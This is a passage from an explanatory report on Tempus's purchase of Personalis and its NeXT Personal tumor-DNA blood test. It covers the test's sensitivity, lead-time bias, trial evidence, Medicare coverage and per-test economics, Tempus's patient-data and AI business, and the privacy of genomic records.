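| British breast study | After surgery | 45% |
| PREDICT-DNA, both breast cancer types | After drugs, before surgery | 55% |
| PREDICT-DNA, patients who relapsed | After surgery | 69% (9 of 13) |

Older tests could have detected some of these, since Garcia-Murillas and colleagues put the usual limit of exome-based tests at about 10 to 100 ppm. Counting only results below 10 ppm is a stricter measure of what those tests would probably miss. In the TRACERx patients, 21% of positive results in adenocarcinoma before surgery and 18% of those in the window after surgery were that low.

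There are few comparisons of NeXT Personal with other tests on the same patients, and they are small. In the British breast study, the team tested 17 patients at diagnosis with both NeXT Personal and a simpler method. NeXT Personal found tumor DNA in all 17, and the simpler method found it in 13. In a comparison with an exome-based test, NeXT Personal found tumor DNA in all 19 patients, and the exome-based test found it in 16. Both comparisons used blood taken while patients still had their tumors, when there is the most tumor DNA to find.

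TRACERx allows a rougher comparison in the setting that matters more. The program's older test caught 49% of relapsing patients within 120 days of surgery and gave a median warning of 119 days, according to *Cellular origins and evolutionary dynamics of plasma cfDNA in solid tumors*, an October 2026 review. NeXT Personal caught 62% and gave a median warning of 158 days. The gap is approximate because the two groups of patients differ, but it suggests that the newer test finds about 13 more relapses in every 100, and some weeks sooner. It still misses more than a third of relapses at that stage.

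Other companies can now reach these levels too. In *Whole-genome sequencing-based tumor-informed circulating tumor DNA monitoring for early detection of recurrence*, a 2026 study of a different whole-genome test in 386 patients, 43% of positive samples were below 100 ppm. Separate studies like these can't show which of the two tests is better. A fair comparison would require splitting the same blood samples between two laboratories.

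### Why an earlier warning may not lengthen life

Suppose two women, Anna and Beth, have identical breast cancers and have surgery on the same day. Both cancers come back. Anna has regular blood tests and Beth has only scans. Suppose also that the drugs for a relapse work no better when a patient starts them early.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | January 2024 | January 2024 |
| Relapse found | January 2025, by blood test | April 2026, by scan |
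| Death | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Survival after relapse was found | 48 months | 33 months |
| Survival after surgery | 60 months | 60 months |

Anna's survival looks 15 months longer when measured from the day the relapse was found, but she doesn't live any longer. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. It can make any early test look as if it saves lives, so the median warning times reported above don't by themselves show whether the tests extend survival.

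Researchers can avoid the bias by measuring time from the same event for every patient, such as surgery or random assignment to a treatment. Early treatment may well help, because a small number of cancer cells is less likely to include some that already resist the drug. But this depends on the drug and the cancer, and some relapses may already be incurable when a test can first detect them.

The warning can also come too late to help much. In c-TRAK TN, a British trial in triple-negative breast cancer, doctors tested patients' blood every three months with an older method and planned to give immunotherapy to those who turned positive. When they scanned the 32 patients assigned to that treatment, 23 already had visible metastases. Only five started the drug, and none cleared their tumor DNA for good. In TRAK-ER, a newer trial in another type of breast cancer, 42.9% of patients already had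 recurrent disease when tumor DNA was first detected, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *The role of ctDNA surveillance is still uncertain in early breast cancer* (2026). A more sensitive test such as NeXT Personal should improve on this, perhaps by a good deal, but someone would still have to show that the patients it catches earlier do better.

### Bladder cancer: a trial in which acting on the result helped

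The best evidence that acting on a ctDNA result can lengthen life comes from IMvigor011, a trial sponsored by the drug company Roche, with results released in October 2025. It enrolled 761 people who had clear scans after surgery to remove their bladders for cancer that had grown into the muscle. Doctors tested their blood with Signatera repeatedly for up to a year.

The researchers randomly assigned 250 patients to the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab or a placebo after their tests turned positive but scans still showed no cancer. Those on the drug lived a median of 9.9 months without the disease coming back, compared with 4.8 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.64, 0.47 to 0.87). They also lived longer overall, a median of 32.8 months compared with 21.1 (hazard ratio 0.59, 0.39 to 0.90).

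Lead-time bias can't explain this, because the same test had found the cancer in both groups and follow-up began at random assignment for both. Patients on placebo could receive other treatment once a relapse appeared, so the trial comes close to directly comparing early treatment with waiting.

Selecting patients with the test seems to have made the difference. An earlier trial, IMvigor010, gave the same drug after surgery without selecting patients by ctDNA and found no overall benefit. In IMvigor011, 357 people stayed negative throughout and didn't get the drug, and about 88% of them were free of disease after two years. That is reassuring, but the trial didn't randomly assign negative patients to treatment, so it can't rule out that the drug would have helped some of them.

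### Colon cancer: less chemotherapy, but no proof that stronger treatment helps

DYNAMIC, an Australian trial from 2022, examined whether a blood test could spare people chemotherapy. Jeanne Tie and colleagues randomly assigned 455 patients with stage II colon cancer to two groups. Doctors used the standard features of the tumor to decide on chemotherapy in one group, and in the other gave it only to patients with a positive ctDNA test four or seven weeks after surgery. The test was tumor-informed, came from Johns Hopkins University and tracked very few mutations per patient.

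In the test-guided group, 15% of patients had chemotherapy, compared with 28% in the other group. After two years, 93.5% of the test-guided group and 92.4% of the other group were alive without a recurrence. Using the test therefore cut chemotherapy use nearly in half without apparent harm. The trial did not show that chemotherapy helped the patients who tested positive, because all of them were meant to get it.

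DYNAMIC-III tested the same approach in nearly 1,000 patients with stage III cancer, which has reached the lymph nodes and is almost always treated with chemotherapy. The results, published in 2025, were less encouraging. Patients in the test-guided group who tested positive got stronger chemotherapy than usual, but they relapsed about as often as those on the usual treatment (hazard ratio 1.11).

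Patients in the test-guided group who tested negative got milder treatment. Only 35% of them had oxaliplatin, a drug that can permanently damage nerves, compared with 89% under standard care. After three years, 85.3% were alive without a recurrence, compared with 88.1% under standard care. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 7.5 percentage points, but the data couldn't rule out a loss of 8. Whether a patient should choose the milder treatment depends partly on personal preference. Many might accept a small extra risk to keep the feeling in their hands and feet.

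In two more trials, treating colorectal cancer patients who tested positive did not clearly help them. In ALTAIR, a Japanese trial that used Signatera, 243 patients with positive tests after cancer treatment received a chemotherapy pill or a placebo. The hazard ratio for recurrence or death was 0.79, but the confidence interval was 0.60 to 1.05, so the difference may be due to chance. COBRA, an American trial in low-risk stage II disease, used a tumor-naive test from Guardant Health. Its organizers stopped it after an early look at 16 patients who had tested positive. Tumor DNA had disappeared in three of the seven untreated patients and one of the nine who had chemotherapy. Some of the positive results were probably false.

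### Can NeXT Personal borrow this evidence?

DYNAMIC, which Northcott and colleagues cited when they introduced NeXT Personal, supports the general idea that ctDNA can guide treatment. But it only partly supports using NeXT Personal this way, because a more sensitive test would sort the same patients differently. A patient with 5 ppm of tumor DNA would very likely have tested negative in DYNAMIC and gone without chemotherapy, but would probably test positive with NeXT Personal and might be treated. The trial can't show whether that treatment would help, and if such cases were common, fewer patients would be spared chemotherapy than in DYNAMIC.

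The argument for borrowing evidence from another test is stronger for negative results. If patients can safely skip a drug after a negative result on a less sensitive test, they should be at least as safe skipping it after a negative result on a more sensitive one, provided the cancer and the alternatives are the same. For positive results, IMvigor011 is persuasive in bladder cancer but provides little evidence about lung or breast cancer, where the drugs differ. *Cellular origins and evolutionary dynamics of plasma cfDNA in solid tumors* describes the evidence from lung cancer trials that act on the result as less mature. The NeXT Personal studies described here were all observational, so researchers did not randomly assign patients to treatment according to the result.

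### What guidelines and doctors advise

In 2022 the European Society for Medical Oncology accepted that residual-disease tests predict relapse in many cancers, but it advised against routine use because no one had shown that the tests could guide treatment. In early 2025 the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many American doctors and insurers follow, found too little evidence for routine ctDNA testing in colon cancer outside trials. It also advised doctors not to reduce treatment because of a test result. Both positions came before the results of DYNAMIC-III and IMvigor011.

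Kathy Miller, a senior editor of the journal that published PREDICT-DNA, wrote alongside the paper in March 2026 that routine use of the test in breast cancer could do harm, because doctors might withhold effective drugs from patients who test negative and give toxic, ineffective drugs to those who test positive. Hunter and colleagues agree that the test needs studies of whether acting on the result helps patients before it changes practice. They suggest using it now to choose patients for trials. A trial of extra treatment could enroll only people with positive results, who relapse so often that a few dozen of them might be enough to tell whether a drug works.

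Black is less willing to wait. He told Busch that the next step is to test whether acting on the signal changes outcomes, but that doctors don't necessarily need a large final-stage trial before they begin: "it just needs someone with the gumption to do it." His argument is strongest for a patient with a positive result who would otherwise get no further treatment, because her risk of relapse is very high and the drugs are already in use. It is much weaker for the woman with lung cancer if her test is negative, since about one in five such patients relapsed in TRACERx.

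## Who pays for the test, and does it make money?

Personalis lost money on the tests it sold to doctors in the first half of 2026, and selling more of them increased its losses. Medicare, the US government's insurance program for people 65 and over and some younger disabled people, had agreed to pay for NeXT Personal in only a few situations. Some private insurers also paid for it. For many of the other tests, Personalis did the laboratory work and received little or no payment.

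### From certificate to coverage

A US laboratory needs a federal certificate before it can test patients' samples and report the results. The law that requires it, CLIA, sets standards for staff, procedures and accuracy. The certificate allows the laboratory to sell a test but doesn't require insurers to pay for it.

Laboratories that sell cancer tests usually want Medicare to agree to pay first, because so many cancer patients are old. Personalis estimates that about half of new solid-tumor cases are in people with Medicare, CLP Magazine reported. MolDX, a program run by the Medicare contractor Palmetto GBA, often makes the decision for molecular tests. Its reviewers use data submitted by the laboratory to judge whether the test measures what it should and whether the result is useful to a doctor. If they are satisfied, Medicare pays for the test for a specific indication, meaning a particular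 group of patients and a particular purpose.

A laboratory therefore has to win coverage cancer by cancer, and sometimes use by use. Personalis had four such decisions for NeXT Personal by the middle of 2026, according to the quarterly report that Personalis (2026) filed in August:

| Use | Decision | Coverage starts |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for recurrence in stage II and III breast cancer | November 2025 | October 7, 2025 |
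| Watching for recurrence in stage I to III non-small-cell lung cancer | February 2026 | January 9, 2026 |
| Following response to immunotherapy in late-stage solid tumors | May 2026 | March 16, 2026 |
| Following response to drugs before surgery in stage II and III triple-negative or HER2-positive breast cancer | May 2026 | April 6, 2026 |

Personalis' *Form 8-K* (2026), which announced the deal in July, mentioned only three indications, perhaps counting the two breast cancer uses as one. NeXT Dx, the company's test for choosing treatment, has had separate Medicare coverage since 2023.

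Colorectal cancer is not on the list, although Tempus's sales agreement allowed it to market the test for that disease. In December 2026, Vilella's *NeoGenomics Wins MolDX Coverage for RaDaR ST MRD Test in Colorectal Cancer* reported that a competitor, NeoGenomics, had won Medicare coverage for the disease first, for a tumor-informed test that watches for recurrence in stages II to IV.

Medicare doesn't require a randomized trial to cover the test. The immunotherapy coverage decision drew on observational data from the Vall d'Hebron institute, according to Personalis (2026). So Medicare's reviewers found the test useful enough to pay for, but coverage doesn't prove its clinical utility.

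Coverage also doesn't determine how much Medicare pays, and the rate can substantially affect a laboratory's finances. For example, Tempus expects that moving the remaining volume of its main tumor-profiling test into a higher-priced Medicare category would bring in about $200 more per test on average, or about $85 million a year.

Private insurers make their own coverage decisions, and many consider treatment guidelines. The cautious US guidelines on colon cancer give them a reason to refuse to pay.

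The woman with lung cancer is 64, so her private insurer decides whether to pay for the test, unless she qualifies for Medicare through a disability. Once she turns 65, Medicare should pay for tests to watch for a recurrence. But the four uses above don't specifically include testing to help with her first decision, whether to have more drugs after surgery.

### What the tests bring in

The August accounts confirmed Personalis's preliminary revenue of $22.4 million for the second quarter of 2026. Only $2.5 million of it, about 11%, came from the 10,384 clinical tests.

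Three quarters of the revenue came from work for drug companies. Merck accounted for 37% of the total and Moderna for 12%. Another 13% came from sequencing genomes for a research program at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The work for drug companies can vary a lot from quarter to quarter because it depends on when they enroll patients in trials.

Dividing clinical revenue by the number of tests gives a rough idea of how much insurers paid per test. The annual figures come from Personalis's 2025 results, and the second-quarter figures come from its release for that quarter (Personalis, 2026). The first-quarter figures are calculated from the half-year revenue and the 33% growth in volume between the two quarters.

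| Period | Clinical tests | Clinical revenue | Revenue per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,285 | $0.8 million | about $240 |
| 2025 | 16,233 | $2.0 million | about $120 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 7,800 | $1.4 million | about $180 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10,384 | $2.5 million | about $245 |

Average revenue per test fell by half in 2025, when volume grew fivefold and Medicare did not cover NeXT Personal, the residual-disease test, for any use until the autumn. The average has since doubled. These averages include NeXT Dx, so NeXT Personal alone may have brought in less per test. Payments can also arrive late, which makes the average look low while volume is growing quickly.

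### What they cost

Personalis doesn't report the cost of a single test in these accounts, but a comparison with the second quarter of 2025 gives a rough idea. The company delivered about 6,900 more clinical tests, and its clinical revenue rose by $2.1 million, or about $300 per additional test. Its "diagnostic test costs" rose by $3.2 million, or about $460 per additional test.

Personalis also paid Tempus fees for selling the test and handling orders and results. These fees rose by $2.9 million, which added about $415 to the cost of each additional test. Each additional test therefore brought in about $300 and cost nearly $900, before any increase in laboratory staff or equipment. Over the quarter, Personalis paid Tempus $3.8 million, more than it collected from all insurers combined.

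Personalis took the loss deliberately, telling investors that it was selling tests ahead of Medicare coverage to gain market share. A doctor who gets used to one company's test may keep ordering it, and a patient who already has a personal panel is unlikely to switch.

The effect shows in Personalis's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work. The margin was 21% in the second quarter, down from 28% a year earlier. Revenue and direct costs both grew by $5.2 million, so gross profit did not grow. In the first quarter of 2026, when Personalis did less work for drug companies, the margin was under 2%. Tempus's diagnostics business had a margin of 63% in the second quarter.

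Personalis made a gross profit of $4.7 million in the second quarter and spent $38.3 million on research, sales and administration. Its net loss was $31.7 million, up from $20.1 million a year earlier. Operations used $48.2 million of cash in the first half of the year, and the company had $212.7 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At that pace, the money would have lasted a little over two years.

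### Why a laboratory can lose more as it sells more

The first tumor-informed test costs more than repeat tests because the laboratory has to sequence two whole genomes and build the panel before it tests any blood.

Suppose a first test costs $2,000, including the panel, and each repeat costs $600. Suppose also that insurers pay for one test in five, at $1,200 each. These numbers are invented, though the resulting average payment of $240 per test is close to what Personalis received.

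| Stage | First tests | Repeat tests | Share paid for | Revenue | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | $0.48 million | $2.60 million | −$2.12 million |
| Volume doubles | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% | $0.96 million | $5.20 million | −$4.24 million |
| Patients keep returning | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20% | $1.92 million | $7.60 million | −$5.68 million |
| Insurers pay for most tests | 2,000 | 6,000 | 80% | $7.68 million | $7.60 million | +$0.08 million |

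Doubling the volume doubles the loss, because the average test costs more than it brings in. Repeat tests lower the average cost, but each one still loses money at these payment rates.

If F is the cost of a first test, R the cost of a repeat and n the number of repeats for every first test, the average cost is

(F + nR) / (1 + n)

The laboratory breaks even when the average payment per test equals the average cost. The average payment is P × s, where P is the price insurers pay and s is the share of tests they pay for. With one repeat for each first test, the average cost is $1,300, so the laboratory would lose money even if insurers paid $1,200 for every test. With three repeats, the average cost falls to $950, and the laboratory breaks even at that price when insurers pay for 79% of tests. With seven repeats, it breaks even when they pay for 65%.

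Fast growth makes the figures look worse for a while, because a new patient's first test costs more than the later ones. Part of the loss is therefore, in effect, an investment. But some patients relapse, die or stop coming, and the investment earns nothing back if the insurer never pays. An insurer might pay more for the first test than for repeats, which would ease the problem.

### Tempus takes on the losses

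Until December 1, 2026, the arrangement favored Tempus, which received a fixed fee for each Personalis test it sold, whether or not an insurer paid. *Q1 Earnings 2026* (Lefkofsky, 2026) put Tempus's average revenue from a residual-disease test at about $470, and about 97% of those tests were Personalis's. Lefkofsky wrote that the plan was to "seed" the market without absorbing major losses.

The purchase ended that protection. The fee is now a transfer within one company, and Tempus collects whatever insurers pay and covers the cost of the laboratory. If nothing had changed since the second quarter, Tempus would have given up almost $4 million a quarter in fees and received $2.5 million in insurance payments, before laboratory costs.

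On Tempus's second-quarter earnings call (Tempus, 2026), Lefkofsky predicted that the economics would "flip" in 2027. Personalis would then be earning a margin on its tests, and Tempus would "kind of wish we had that deal instead of our deal." He also expected Tempus's own cash flow to keep improving in 2027 despite the acquisition. In his letter for the quarter, he described Personalis as coming out of a period of heavy investment and losses, though its losses were still growing.

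He has tied the sales effort to insurance payments. Only about 10% of Tempus's salespeople were selling residual-disease tests in mid-2026, and Tempus had phased in their work based on which uses insurers paid for. Even so, they sold about 9,000 tests in the second quarter, up from about 6,500 in the first. More of the sales force will sell the test over time. But while the average order loses money, a big sales push would mostly add to the losses, so it makes sense for Tempus to wait until payments nearly cover costs.

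### Can the test break even?

The quickest improvement would come from payments for tests that Tempus already sells. The two decisions of May 2026 had little time to affect second-quarter revenue, and further uses may follow. Chris Hall, Personalis's chief executive, said in August that the company still expected clinical revenue to grow by more than 500% in 2026. That implies more than $12 million for the year, with at least $8 million needed in the second half, twice as much as in the first.

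Even meeting Hall's target would leave a large gap between revenue and cost per test. Personalis (2026) expected to deliver 43,000 to 45,000 tests in 2026, but withdrew that forecast after agreeing to the deal. If it delivered 44,000 and met Hall's target, revenue in the second half would average a little over $300 a test. In the second quarter, the direct costs of each additional test were about $460, not counting the cost of selling it.

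Costs should come down too. Personalis has been automating its laboratory and investing in newer sequencing machines, and it expects larger volumes to lower the cost of each test in the long run. The average cost will fall further as more patients return for repeat tests. Tempus can also save money by combining offices and management, and its sales staff already visit many of the same doctors.

There are several reasons to doubt that this will happen by 2027. One is that coverage has already taken longer than Personalis hoped. In 2024 it gave its executives stock options that would vest if Medicare agreed to certain kinds of coverage by the end of 2025. Not all of those decisions came in time, and the company canceled some of the options.

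Private insurers may also wait for studies that prove the test's clinical utility before covering it, and such studies take years. Work has begun on one, which Personalis (2025) described in its third-quarter 2025 results. It is designed to show that the test can guide treatment in a common type of breast cancer and prevent relapse.

A larger sales force could delay the break-even point. More salespeople would bring in more new patients, and a patient's first test costs more to run than later ones. Some doctors would also order the test for cancers that Medicare doesn't cover, and Tempus would have to turn those orders away or run the tests at a loss.

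Covering the cost of each test wouldn't be enough to make the business profitable. If each test earned $500 after laboratory costs, Tempus would need to sell about 67,000 more tests a quarter, over six times the mid-2026 volume of 10,384, to offset Personalis's second-quarter operating loss of $33.6 million. Lower overheads and income from drug companies would reduce the number of tests needed, but it would still be far above the mid-2026 volume.

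### The $20 billion market

Tempus and Personalis justify these losses by pointing to the size of the market. In their joint announcement, they called residual-disease testing "a $20 billion opportunity", and Lefkofsky repeats the figure in his letters to investors. The announcement has a footnote for its estimate of 2.1 million new US cancer diagnoses in 2026, but gives no source or calculation for the $20 billion. It also doesn't make clear what period or which countries the figure covers.

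If the figure refers to annual US sales, it is about $9,500 per new diagnosis. At the invented price of $1,200, that would be about 17 million paid tests a year, or eight per new diagnosis. This is possible because people diagnosed in earlier years would also need testing, sometimes several times a year. But doctors would have to test most cancer patients regularly, and insurers would have to pay for nearly all the tests.

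The $20 billion figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how large the market could become if the tests gain both supporting evidence and coverage. In the second quarter of 2026, Personalis's clinical tests were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $10 million a year, or 0.05% of that figure.

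## What does AI have to do with the deal?

AI has little to do with how Personalis's blood test works. Tempus's main AI-related argument for the purchase is that the test results will make its patient data more valuable to drug companies, but this was still a plan when the deal closed. In its July slides, Tempus described the purchase as bringing residual-disease testing into an "AI-enabled precision oncology platform". That description mixes the software inside the blood test with two separate businesses, AI tools for doctors and the sale of data and models to drug companies.

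### Software inside the test

NeXT Personal depends heavily on software, but an ordinary statistical test with a fixed threshold decides whether a result is positive. The error filtering that Personalis keeps secret may include machine learning, but nothing in the published method learns from patients' medical records, so combining the test with Tempus's data library won't by itself make the test more sensitive.

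Tempus's own test, xM, uses machine learning to recognize cancer from DNA methylation. If some patients had both xM and Personalis's more sensitive test, NeXT Personal, Tempus could use the NeXT Personal results to train xM to distinguish real faint signals from noise. Tempus says it is working on a new version of xM, but it hasn't announced a plan to train it this way.

### AI tools for doctors

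Tempus already offers doctors several AI programs. Next searches medical records for patients who have missed recommended care, and TIME matches patients with clinical trials. The Algos programs work out a diagnosis or a risk from data the hospital already has. Tempus says these products bring in "relatively small amounts of revenue today".

Tempus plans to connect them with NeXT Personal. The software might flag that the woman with lung cancer is overdue for a blood test, or search for a suitable trial when her tumor DNA starts to rise. The trial search would probably be more useful to her. A reminder to test every three months earns Tempus money whether or not the testing helps her, and there is little evidence yet that it would. Doctors could trust such reminders more if the reminders followed independent guidelines, which have so far been cautious about routine testing.

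### The data library

By mid-2026 Tempus had more than 50 million patient records and was connected to about 7,000 healthcare providers, according to its second-quarter letter.

One of these records might begin when the woman's doctor orders a Tempus tumor profile. The laboratory lists the tumor's mutations and may scan a slide of the tissue. Her hospital supplies her diagnosis, drugs, scan reports and doctors' notes. Tempus links all of this to a code and removes her name and other identifying details before researchers see it. When the hospital later reports a relapse, Tempus can add it under the same code.

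Drug companies pay for data that links patients' mutations to their treatments and outcomes, because mutations alone can't show which patients a drug helps. Researchers search the library through Lens, Tempus's online platform, where they can select a group of similar patients and analyze their de-identified records.

Few of the 50 million records are likely to be this complete. The data that Tempus used to train a model for the drug company AstraZeneca gives a better idea of what the library contains:

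| Training data | Amount | Average per patient record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records covering a period of time | 2.5 million | |
| Pages of clinical notes | more than 250 million | about 100 |
| Digitized medical images | 450,000 | 0.18 |
| DNA and RNA sequences | 500,000 | 0.2 |

These records are about 5% of the library. At most one in five can include a sequence, and fewer than one in five can include an image. Tempus may have left out many other records because they have nothing to do with cancer. Still, a researcher who needs notes, images and sequences from the same patients has far fewer than 50 million to work with.

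### Selling data and models

Lefkofsky reported that Tempus's Data & Applications business had revenue of $87.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 40.5% from a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue was $93.2 million, up 28%. The half-year total of $180.2 million includes revenue from other services, such as helping to run clinical trials. Data licensing and modeling, which Tempus reports together, grew 36% in the second quarter, even though a license to a joint venture with SoftBank ended.

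Some customers license Tempus's data to analyze, and others pay to train their own AI models on it, using computers that Tempus provides. Customers used to download the files, but these newer models stay on Tempus's systems. Tempus calls the change "highly advantageous". It probably also makes customers less likely to leave, since they would have to rebuild their models elsewhere.

The AstraZeneca project is a foundation model, a large model trained on varied data so researchers can adapt it to many tasks. In November 2025, Tempus expected first versions in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Tempus AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tempus reported delivering the first version to AstraZeneca in the second quarter. Computing costs helped push the business's adjusted gross margin down from 74% to 71%.

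AstraZeneca has since extended the partnership by five years, according to the German news report *Milliardenmarkt im Visier* (2026). This suggests that AstraZeneca finds the work useful, but it doesn't show how accurate the model's predictions are.

Another contract gives a rough idea of what patient records are worth. Tempus agreed to supply neurology data to Pathos AI, a drug developer, for up to $55 million over five years. Tempus promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the target of 500,000 records, according to EconoTimes' *Tempus Sets $55 Million Ceiling for Pathos Neurology Data Contract* (2026). If Tempus met the target and earned the full amount, it would receive $110 per record.

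### What Personalis adds

One addition is whole-genome tumor profiles. Tempus's main tumor test covers 648 genes. That is usually enough to find mutations that a drug can target, but some patterns only become clear with many more mutations. Tobacco smoke, for example, tends to cause particular kinds of DNA damage across the genome. Researchers could check whether patterns like this are related to how patients respond to a drug.

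The other addition is repeated blood measurements from the same patient. Suppose the woman's cancer comes back and she starts immunotherapy. Her tumor DNA is at 800 ppm before the first dose, 90 ppm after six weeks and undetectable at three months. At nine months it is detectable again, at 40 ppm, and at 14 months a scan shows that the cancer is growing. A single tumor profile would have recorded only her mutations. The blood tests also show roughly when the drug began to work and when it began to fail, and they show the failure five months before the scan does.

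With enough patients like her, researchers could compare tumors that escaped the drug early with those that escaped late. Drug companies could also learn sooner whether a new drug is working. In its slides, Tempus cites a study of patients on immunotherapy in which those whose tumor DNA fell early lived 20.6 months, compared with 5.7 months for the others.

That large difference doesn't prove that a company can compare two drugs by their effect on tumor DNA instead of survival. Patients whose tumor DNA falls may have had less aggressive cancers to begin with, and a drug that lowers tumor DNA more than another may not extend life more. Researchers would need randomized trials that measure both tumor DNA and survival to find out.

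The amount of new data is also small. Personalis had delivered roughly 35,000 clinical tests by mid-2026. Even if each came from a different patient, that many records at $110 each would be worth less than $4 million. Cancer records with whole genomes should be worth more, and Tempus can license the same record to several customers. But the existing data alone can't explain a price of $1.5 billion, so the purchase depends much more on future sales of the test.

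Personalis has sequenced many other genomes for drug companies and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Tempus may not be allowed to add these to its library, because such contracts often leave control of the data with the customer. In August Tempus called even the repeated residual-disease results a "potential addition".

### Can a tumor feature predict who turns positive?

Suppose a drug company wants to know whether an immunotherapy drug works less well in lung cancers with a broken copy of the STK11 gene. The numbers in this example are invented.

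The researchers first choose patients who took the drug after surgery and had a negative blood test at the start. The outcome is a positive test within a year. They write down these definitions before looking at the results so that they can't later pick the ones that give the most impressive answer.

They then search the library and find 400 patients. Some of them stopped having blood tests before the year was over.

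| | Broken STK11 | Working STK11 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 300 |
| Had blood tests for the full year | 70 | 240 |
| Turned positive, among those tested | 28 (40%) | 48 (20%) |
| Rate if all missing patients stayed negative | 28% | 16% |
| Rate if all missing patients turned positive | 58% | 36% |

Patients with the broken gene seem twice as likely to turn positive. But the two possible ranges, 28% to 58% and 16% to 36%, overlap, so the missing patients could in principle account for the whole difference. Some may have become too ill to return, died, changed hospitals or lost insurance. Tempus's medical records would help because they may show deaths or relapses that the blood tests missed.

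Selection bias is harder to fix. A patient enters the study only if the hospital had enough tumor tissue to build a panel, the doctor chose this test and someone was willing to run it at the price the insurer paid. If doctors ordered the test for nearly everyone with a working gene, but only for the patients they worried about most among those with a broken one, the second group would do worse even if the gene had no effect. The timing of tests also matters, because a patient tested every month will usually get a first positive result sooner than one tested every six months.

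Even a real difference between the groups wouldn't show that the drug works less well in one of them. The researchers also need to know what happens to similar patients who don't take it. Here are two possibilities:

| Turned positive within a year | Broken STK11 | Working STK11 |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 40% | 20% |
| Without the drug, possibility A | 60% | 30% |
| Without the drug, possibility B | 40% | 40% |

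Under possibility A, the drug cuts the risk of relapse by a third in both groups. In that case, cancers with the broken gene are more dangerous, but those patients should still get the drug. Under possibility B, the drug halves the risk for patients with a working gene and does nothing for patients with a broken one. Results from patients who took the drug look the same in both cases. Ordinary medical records can include untreated patients, but their doctors had reasons for not giving them the drug, and those reasons may also affect relapse. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random.

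The researchers would probably test more than one gene, because whole genomes offer thousands of features to try. If they tested 1,000 features that had no connection with the drug, about 50 would still pass the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance.

So they need to test their finding on patients whose data wasn't used in the search, preferably from hospitals outside Tempus's network. An AI model can learn quirks in its training data, such as the way one hospital stains its slides or which patients it sends for testing. If the researchers check the model on more data from the same hospitals, it may look accurate only because the same quirks are present. Stored blood and tissue from a finished randomized trial would be especially useful, since they would come from new patients and allow a fair comparison with people who didn't get the drug.

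### How good are Tempus's models?

Tempus has shown that its software can predict some useful things, but the results the company highlighted in 2026 don't establish that the software improves patient outcomes.

Tempus reports that the AstraZeneca model sorted lung cancer patients with EGFR gene mutations by how they responded to standard treatment, and predicted which patients responded in several clinical trials, some of them blinded. Blinded trials are a good test because no one can adjust the model to fit results they haven't seen. But the letter gives no accuracy figures or comparison with simpler predictors such as cancer stage. Because the EGFR patients all received standard treatment, the model may have identified those with milder disease, as in possibility A, without learning anything about which drug suits them.

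In October 2026, Tempus (2026) presented a study of more than 60,000 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer at a European cancer conference. The software analyzed routine microscope images of tumor tissue to identify patients likely to have any of 12 biomarkers, so that doctors could send them for proper testing. Its sensitivity was above 80% for each biomarker.

That could help hospitals that don't test everybody. But with a sensitivity just above 80%, the software would miss almost one in five patients with the biomarker. If a hospital used it to rule out testing, some of those patients would lose the chance of an effective drug. Its value also depends on how many patients it flags unnecessarily, since a program that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%.

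Tempus also cites a multicenter study in the journal *Heart Rhythm* of software that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation risk in heart tracings. The company presented the study as evidence that the software's results are reproducible in practice. The finding is reassuring about the software but has no bearing on residual disease.

### Work for drug companies and the melanoma therapy

Drug companies provided most of Personalis's revenue before the takeover. From 2024, its partnership with Tempus also covered sales of NeXT Personal to drug companies for research, according to MedCity News' *Expecting Massive Test Growth in Cancer & More*.

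Personalis's best-known project for drug companies is the sequencing for intismeran autogene, a melanoma therapy that Merck and Moderna are developing together. The therapy is made separately for each patient.

A surgeon removes the melanoma, and the laboratory lists its mutations, much as it does for NeXT Personal. Moderna's software then predicts which mutations produce altered protein fragments that the immune system could recognize, and selects up to 34. Moderna makes a strand of messenger RNA that instructs the patient's cells to produce those fragments, which are meant to train immune cells to attack any cancer that still carries the same mutations. Patients also receive Merck's immunotherapy drug Keytruda.

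In an earlier randomized trial of 157 people with high-risk melanoma, 79% of those who got both treatments were alive without a recurrence after 18 months, compared with 62% on Keytruda alone. In August 2026 the two companies announced another melanoma result, and Tempus's shares rose, according to Insider Monkey's *Tempus AI (TEM) Jumped on Moderna’s Melanoma Win*.

Investors had some reason to connect the two. Each patient's tumor must be sequenced to make the therapy, so approval could turn work for a few trials into steady orders. But Merck and Moderna could split that work among several laboratories or move it elsewhere. The trials tested the therapy, so their success doesn't show that NeXT Personal can guide treatment or that Tempus's models work. Moderna's AI is arguably the most relevant here, because it chooses which mutations the therapy targets.

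Merck signed a large data agreement with Tempus in early 2026. It is also a Personalis shareholder and agreed to vote for the merger, according to Tempus' *Form S-4 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Objections to selling patient data

The woman with lung cancer had a blood test to find out whether she still has cancer, and she may not expect a company to sell a copy of her medical record to drug companies. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally allows this without her permission once the record is de-identified. A company can de-identify the record by removing 18 listed kinds of identifying detail, or by having an expert determine that the risk of anyone recognizing her is very small.

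One objection is that a patient who has just learned that she has cancer is in a poor position to study a consent form, and even if the form mentions research, she may not take that to include a commercial license. Another is that Tempus earns revenue from her record and a drug company may earn far more, while she may still have to pay for the drug. Her data would also be hard to withdraw after a company has trained a model on it.

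Privacy is a particular concern with genomes because each person's is unique, apart from identical twins, and relatives share long stretches of theirs. Someone with access to another DNA database might be able to identify an unnamed genome. Personalis sequences a patient's whole normal genome, so its data carries more of this risk than a list of tumor mutations does. A long series of blood tests could also make a record easier to recognize, especially if the dates are accurate.

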